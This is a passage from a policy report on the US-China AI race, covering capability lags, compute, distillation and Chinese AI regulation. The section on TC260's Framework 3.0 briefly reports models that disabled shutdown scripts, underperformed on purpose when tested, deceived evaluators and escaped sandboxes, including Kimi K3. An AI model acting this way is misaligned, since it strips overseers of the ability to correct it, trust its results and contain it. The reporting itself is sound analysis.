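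Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions afterwards. Triolo considers 2027 critical because it should become clear that year whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A Chinese government adviser who spoke anonymously to The Straits Times called the restrictions a "window period" in which China could develop its own industry, but admitted that its chips still lagged.

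The delay from tighter controls would help the United States most if the decisive advances in AI come before about 2028, while Chinese factories are still short of memory. If those advances come in the 2030s, the controls will have slowed several generations of Chinese models, but the United States may then face a competitor it can no longer deny chips.

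## How good Chinese models are and how much compute they took

If Chinese developers are short of chips, their models should be behind American ones. Analysts agree that Chinese models are behind, but estimates of the capability lag (the time between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it) ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months in 2026.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

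The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI scores AI models with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and puts the probability that the model solves the task at σ(θ − δ). σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. CAISI chose the θ and δ values that best fit the successes and failures of all the models, which puts the models on a single scale.

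On this scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance. To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted each country's leading models by release date and compared the trends. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier.

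The nine tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96 or 97 percent on three competitions. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 46 percent to 79 on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles and 44 to 78 on PortBench, where a model rewrites programs in another programming language. Hidden questions matter because models can learn the answers to public ones during training, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

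DeepSeek's published results gave a much shorter lag, putting V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. But it gave the five fields equal weight, and V4 Pro did badly in hacking and abstract reasoning, which had only one test each. A different mix of tests could have produced a shorter lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates a longer lag than DeepSeek's benchmarks suggest, placing the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

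### Tests of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It may slightly underestimate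 the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

In April 2026 two American models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the next Chinese flagship, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still well short of the new level in July. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

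The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap reflects what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do. The institutes call the assessment preliminary and don't estimate the lag in months. McGuire, interviewed by Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, interprets the result as a lag of about six months.

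### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to CAISI's. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average mostly describes models released before 2026. A newer Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Four months may understate the difference, because the average gap in points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

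*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent count of how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high and the publication of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November.

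By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. The lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Customers could use Kimi K3 eleven days before Moonshot published its weights, and counting from that earlier date would cut Raschka's figure for the model from 95 days to 84.

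### Why the answers differ

Kimi K3 attracted the widest range of estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps) in which K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best public American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. But Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3* (2026) says the company's model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably worse to use.

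Two blog posts give more careful estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the lag on two indexes by comparing K3 with the nearest American models and by fitting trend lines. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) bases its estimate on a broader judgement of benchmarks and practical use.

| Estimate | Basis | Kimi K3's lag in months |
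|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Raschka | A different Artificial Analysis index, on the day of the weights' release | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | Epoch AI's index, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| McGuire | Joint British-American hacking test | about 6 |
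| thezvi | Overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. The index behind scaling01's lowest figures puts 58 percent of its weight on short coding problems and agent tasks, which developers everywhere commonly target. Epoch AI's index gives hard benchmarks more weight, and on Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot published 35 results of its own, of which 24 were for vision or agent tasks and none for hacking, biology or long documents.

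Benchmarks with public questions also make open models look better. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI's results for V4 Pro followed the same pattern.

Most of these comparisons leave out models that American laboratories have not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a model of about the same ability. Counting from internal use would have added more than three months to the lag at that point. Chinese companies also use their models before release (Moonshot used an early K3 to program its chips), so the correction should be smaller than that. scaling01 thinks American laboratories' longer safety testing accounts for about a month of the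 difference.

Another way to measure the gap is by how long Chinese models take to reach a level that US models have already reached. In July, scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its limited release. That projection now looks too slow, because K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview's release, though the two indexes may not agree.

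Some studies compare countries, while AISI and Raschka compare open models with closed ones. In 2026 the distinction makes little difference, because the best open models are Chinese. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. But China also has closed models, including some of Alibaba's, and a Chinese company may have a better model than its best open release.

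The broad tests suggest that Chinese models were four to eight months behind US models up to summer 2026. K3.1 Pro may have shortened that lag, and a test with hidden questions would be the best way to find out.

### How Chinese laboratories save compute

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply use more compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reports. Chinese developers have published much of the resulting work.

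Their largest saving in compute comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many small networks called experts. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 picks 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. A model of V4 Pro's size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 33 times as much arithmetic.

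But the chips must hold all the experts in memory, since the next token may need any of them. Even at four bits per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes, as much as 18 H100s can hold. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. The design reduces the arithmetic but needs a lot of fast memory, the scarcest part in Chinese chip production.

DeepSeek has also reduced the computation and memory needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the model must store data about every earlier token. V4 merges the stored data for neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some of its layers then use only the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and use them all. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro does 27 percent as much arithmetic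 per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and stores 10 percent as much data. This helps most with long documents or tasks. DeepSeek compressed the stored data further in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the new design as a starting point for further scaling, so the company evidently sees efficiency as a way to build more capable models.

A third method is to store parameters in four bits, which DeepSeek and Moonshot both train their models to tolerate. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this saves memory but does not speed up arithmetic on existing chips, though future hardware could make the arithmetic a third more efficient.

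These methods do not necessarily give China an advantage over the United States. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of K2, released a year earlier. That is close to the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite for AI in general. American developers also build mixture-of-experts models, such as Amazon's Ergo. They publish less about their methods than Chinese developers do, so outsiders can't tell who is ahead in efficiency.

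### Training compute, model by model

The six in the standard formula for training compute (6 × parameters used per token × training tokens) comes from the arithmetic of training. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

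6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI gives almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10²⁴. The table uses the estimate above for DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2, it applies the formula to the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* and *Kimi K2* (2025). The other estimates come from Epoch AI, which marks those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
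|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

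V4 Pro took less than half as much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier. GPT-5 is a more useful comparison because it performed about as well as V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and took about a seventh of the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, eight months of progress would halve the compute needed, so a further reduction of more than threefold remains unexplained. Part of it may be error, since the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and the formula leaves out V4 Pro's post-training. Better data, better engineering and distillation could account for the rest.

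Grok 4 is a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs, because GPT-5 beat it a month after Grok 4's release with about an eighth of the compute. Comparisons with Grok 4 can therefore exaggerate how efficient Chinese developers are. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with little more than a hundredth of the compute.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b allow a fairer comparison, because they came out within two weeks of each other in summer 2025 and each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Alibaba's model scored 146 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's scored 141, so the Chinese model did at least as well with about the same compute, though the error ranges overlap.

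Chinese training runs are also growing, which suggests that their developers are not content with small models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as V4 Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much as K2 took a year earlier.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a normal technique. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects and then distilled them into V4. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

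The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts had Claude write out its reasoning step by step. Others had it grade answers, and a developer can use those grades to train a model by trial and error. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual employees, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a submission to a House committee.

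After the release of Kimi K3, the White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the company had built an internal platform to do this while avoiding detection (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). According to Quartz (2026), he accused it of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand as well.

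China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls.

The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. The start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to download, while Anthropic says the Chinese companies broke its terms and got round its ban. The ministry also points to the short time between American and Chinese releases. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when K3 came out. That is too short for Fable 5 to account for K3's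 basic abilities, but it could have affected the last stages of K3's training.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Still, its account is specific enough to make some distillation very likely. McGuire adds that K3 often calls itself Claude, but this is weaker evidence, because a model could learn to do so from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the internet.

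Distilling from the 16 million exchanges can't replace pre-training. Even if each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 160 billion, about half a percent of the 33 trillion tokens in V4 Pro's pre-training. But distillation can make post-training much cheaper, since a modest number of good examples can teach a model to plan or use tools. McGuire accepts that distillation replaces only part of the training process and concludes that Washington should deny China the chips for the rest. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones.

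### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A developer with too few chips to serve users around the world has good reason to publish its models, because cloud companies abroad can then run them on their own chips. The developer earns less this way, as Z.ai found with GLM 5.3 Flash, but it gains users and a reputation that it could not otherwise get. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) also presents the Chinese approach as a response to American restrictions on chips.

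Releasing open-weight models is also an effective way to compete. In July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most business tasks don't need the best model, so a cheaper one a few months behind can win customers. Brookings compares this with how Chinese carmakers and electronics companies took market share from American ones. Foreign users can also become political allies. The commerce ministry's statement cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

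Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with the older Claude models in its comparison. Kimi K3 is much less of a bargain. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which McGuire says is more than some versions of the American flagships cost.

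Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that people will use it. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had less than 5 percent as many downloads after a month as OpenAI's gpt-oss had a month after its own release. Companies with plenty of chips also publish weights when it suits them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Amazon did with Ergo.

A lack of chips doesn't seem to fully explain why Chinese companies release their models openly. If it did, the best-supplied companies would keep theirs closed. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, but after K3 it announced Qwen3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it planned to publish the weights, NDTV reports. Once one company gives away a strong model, its rivals find it harder to charge for theirs. The shortage probably helped make open release common in China,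 and competition could now keep it going even if chips became plentiful.

### What a short lag does to assumption 1

Assumption 1 is that frontier AI needs many specialised chips. When the frontier moves quickly, even a large disadvantage in compute produces a short lag, so the assumption could still hold though Chinese developers are only months behind with a small share of the world's compute.

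The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together they advance the frontier as much as a twelvefold increase in compute each year would. A developer that used the same methods as the leader but always had a seventh of the compute, the ratio between China and the United States in the customs data, would reach the leader's present level once its effective compute had grown sevenfold. By this rough calculation, that would take log 7 ÷ log 12 = 0.78 years, or about nine months, close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

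The shorter estimates of the lag are harder to explain by compute alone. A four-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only 2.3 times, and Raschka's 64 days to about 1.5 times. China's share of company-owned chips has been shrinking, yet AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed. Rented and smuggled chips may explain part of this.

Supporters of the assumption reply that following takes less compute than leading. A leading laboratory uses a lot of compute on experiments, many of which fail, while a follower can see which ideas worked and try those first. The follower can also save compute by distilling the leader's models. scaling01 lists both among the possible reasons for China's rapid progress. On this view, V4 Pro's training compute shows how much compute it takes to reach a level someone else has already reached, and a Chinese laboratory would need far more to get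 there first.

This is plausible, but nobody has measured the saving. DeepSeek's work on attention and K3's results in front-end coding show that Chinese developers do more than copy. But no Chinese model matches the best American model of the same month on any of the broad tests, and K3 is far too large for ordinary computers, so the evidence does not yet refute assumption 1.

For now, the assumption holds for reaching the frontier first but is much weaker for staying a few months behind it, which limits what denying China compute can achieve. By the same rough calculation, cutting China's compute to a tenth of what it would otherwise be would add about eleven months to the lag. That could matter a great deal if the decisive advances are close, but Chinese developers would still reach each American milestone within about two years.

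## How far Beijing controls its AI developers

A limit on training would achieve little if Chinese companies could ignore it, so the draft treaty assumes that Beijing can make them comply (assumption 5). Chinese regulators have a lot of power over AI companies, but they have mostly used it to control what the public sees. A training run happens long before there is a product to regulate.

### Rules for public services

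The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Before launch, the company may have to pass a security assessment and file the service with regulators. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

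The Measures also cover how the company trained its model. The company has duties over pre-training data and annotation (the labelling of data by people), and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. A more detailed standard, which CSET has translated, sets out how companies should oversee their data and models' answers. It lists more than 30 risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, and gives guidance on answering questions about China's political system.

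These duties apply only when a company offers a service to the public. As Zhao describes the Measures, they would probably not cover an enormous model that a company trained and used only in its own laboratory. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, may not clearly count as providing a service either. Regulators can find out afterwards how a company trained its chatbot, but the Measures give them no obvious opportunity to stop the training.

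Officials have considered stepping in earlier. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies proposed ethics rules that would require a second review by experts for some AI research, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. This review would apply to systems that merge people with machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making. The rules select projects by their purpose, so a large general-purpose training run might not need the second review.

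### A compute threshold for exports

China has proposed one rule with a compute threshold, but it concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, such as its weights or source code, if the model meets any of three tests:

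- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a California law, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. In October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had more than 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk considers parameters the better measure of the Chinese frontier because mixture-of-experts models use few FLOP for their size. However, a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by making its model slightly smaller.

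The draft would not stop a company from training a model of any size in China. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. The Ministry of Commerce promises almost immediate licences for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public.

Still, to apply the threshold, officials would need to know how much compute a model took, and a negotiated limit would require the same information. Officials have already started collecting some data. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the licences are only a proposal. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim register and thinks officials want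 better data before they decide what to license.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to state media cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* that MiniMax confirmed registering recent models and some forthcoming ones. The ministry therefore knew about the forthcoming models before the public did.

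Moving abroad does not necessarily free a company from Chinese control. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and forced the companies to undo it.

### Framework 3.0

Chinese officials share some of the fears of treaty supporters. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance. The committee warns in the preface that models are starting to improve themselves, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. The framework came out on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

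TC260 also describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or gain unauthorized access to systems. Its examples come from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled their shutdown scripts, and some performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. Others escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores.

The warnings have become more concrete each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2024 framework treated AI that copies itself and seeks power as a future possibility. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. By September 2026 there were real incidents to cite, including one in August in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

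TC260's list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls, because they can cut off chips and software. Chinese officials who agree to discuss AI safety may therefore have American chip policy in mind as well as models that escape human control.

Zhao says TC260 asks developers to check safety during training. Its advice on AI agents is more detailed. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that TC260 recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve risky actions. TC260 also sorts AI systems into five levels of risk, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

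All of this is guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to continuing access during training. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports.

But guidance can lead to binding rules. Alibaba and Huawei helped write the 2025 version alongside government bodies, and the Carnegie Endowment thought it might become a foundation for later policy. This has begun to happen with agents. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) has ordered work on a mandatory national standard called basic safety requirements for agent applications. As its title suggests, the standard covers the use of agents, and it may do little to restrict the training of the models behind them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance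 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding AI rules and preferred to exert influence through TC260's annual updates. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

### Tightening and loosening since 2017

Beijing's willingness to restrict its companies has varied widely. The Carnegie Endowment explains this as a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong.

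From 2017 to early 2020 the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. It then cracked down on technology companies. Officials halted the share listing of Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies took seats on the boards of some companies. The government also nearly destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Given this record, it could almost certainly order its largest technology companies to stop a training run.

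ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed Chinese leaders that they were behind, at a time when the economy was weak. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version three months later was much softer, so the companies got the rule changed before it took effect rather than defying it.

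Carnegie bases its theory on only three changes of direction, and the pandemic and the property crisis also affected policy in those years. But if Carnegie is right, Beijing would be under the most pressure to relax a limit on training when Chinese models were behind, as they are now. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders have been more confident about technology, but the economy has stayed weak, so Carnegie finds the next change of direction hard to predict.

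Some rules from the stricter period, such as a duty to spread "positive energy" through recommendation algorithms, were also too vague to enforce. Officials could at least measure compliance with a cap on compute.

### Local governments that compete for AI companies

Beijing also depends on provinces and cities, whose officials earn promotion by acting on its priorities. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, provinces compete to attract AI investment, and those that want money from the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund usually have to contribute some of their own.

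Much of this competition consists of making compute cheaper. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power to train models. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

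Central planners can use these incentives to steer companies. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute, which supports the national policy of self-reliance. A cap on training would be harder to enforce this way, because local officials would have to hold back the companies they had just paid to attract. A mayor who did so would lose an achievement to show superiors, while the benefit would go to the whole country or the world. But the voucher schemes should leave records of who rents compute and how much, which central inspectors could use.

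China regulates algorithms closely and subsidises the buildings and machines that AI needs, according to American Affairs, while governments in the United States regulate AI software lightly but make it slow to build data centres and power plants. Chinese officials therefore have years of practice controlling what models produce, but with compute they have mostly worked to provide more of it. The exceptions are the orders against Nvidia's chips, which kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the country. Those orders helped Chinese chipmakers, however, whereas a training cap would not benefit any domestic companies in that way.

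The central government has also not yet committed to one approach to AI. It supports language models, robots and industrial uses at once, so nobody has seen how well it could move the whole industry in a single direction.

### What inspectors have found

Regulators enforce the rules vigorously where violations are easy to see. In a 2025 campaign against unregistered AI products and other abuses, Shanghai's internet regulator had platforms remove more than 820,000 items, act against 1,400 accounts and take down 2,700 AI agents by June, according to Mondaq.

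Beijing's control works less well inside companies. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results of the 2026 inspections of registered AI models and services. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, more than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. Over 200 services lacked proof that they had met China's security-grading rules. Leading developers had left the vetting and training of data labellers entirely to suppliers, whom they did not supervise.

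Many companies also believed they had no duties of their own if they built a product on a model someone else had filed. The bureau replied that they do have duties, and that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove a service is safe. It found that most operators focused on reducing wrong output from their models and had weak control over data and security.

The inspectors may have chosen companies they already suspected, so 60 percent may be too high for the industry as a whole. Even so, these companies were registered and subject to rules more than two years old. The results show that the state can inspect a developer's training data, and that it often finds the rules have had little effect on that data.

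### Moonshot removes hacking material

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026 Moonshot deliberately made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model worse at cyberattacks. The company removed hacking material from the mid-training data and from the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

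Moonshot measured the effect of removing the material by comparing the model with a similar version that had kept it. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent and the other version scored 90.5 percent, so the model failed twice as often. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Removing the material before release makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out safeguards added later. Tests of the earlier Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes had shown the need for this. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

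No published rule appears to have required the change. Framework 3.0 is guidance, and the export restrictions on hacking technology were still a draft. But the ministries had published that draft only a week earlier, and it would ban exports of some AI tools for generating malicious code and require licences for some that find software flaws. Moonshot therefore had good reason to show restraint before the rules became final. Officials may also have asked for the change in private.

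Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American models were well ahead at hacking when K3 came out, and while that lead lasts, a Chinese company can keep this promise without giving up much. The case shows that a Chinese developer can hold back one dangerous ability and still release a strong model, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a limit on its models' overall capability.

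### Imposing a limit and proving it

Beijing could probably impose a limit on the largest training runs. Few Chinese companies have enough chips for such a run, officials know which ones do, and state-linked investors fund much of their hardware. The crackdown on Alibaba and the reversal of the Manus sale show that the leadership can stop a company when it decides to. Assumption 5 is therefore fairly strong for such a limit, provided the leadership continues to want it.

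The case that Beijing could enforce an agreement is much weaker for the 2025 draft treaty, which would require it to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, including those in universities and small companies. Hundreds of registered AI services have not completed basic security paperwork, even though their owners, unlike those of unregistered clusters, had already made themselves known to the state. Local governments would have little reason to help find the clusters.

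Foreigners would find it hard to confirm that either kind of limit was working. Chinese regulators can demand to see training data, but they don't share what they find with other governments, and Lianhe Zaobao's account of the police inspections names no companies. News of the first export registrations came from state media and MiniMax.

Open release makes it a little easier to check how much computing power a developer used. Anyone can read the number of parameters from a published model's files and, if the developer discloses how much text it used, estimate the training compute. But a developer that wanted to hide a larger run could understate the amount of text or keep the model to itself. The British and American institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, even though it was a finished model that Moonshot wanted people to use.

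Chinese developers could accept a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP today without changing anything, so their compliance would be weak evidence that Beijing controls them. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out every DeepSeek flagship since V3. To enforce that limit, Beijing would have to stop companies from training models at their current scale, and other governments would need access to Chinese data centres, or very good intelligence, to know whether it had done so.

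## What China has offered and refused in talks

Even if China's government can make its developers obey a limit on AI, it may not want one. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. Beijing has accepted a narrow rule on nuclear weapons in that time, but it has not publicly offered to restrict AI development.

### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

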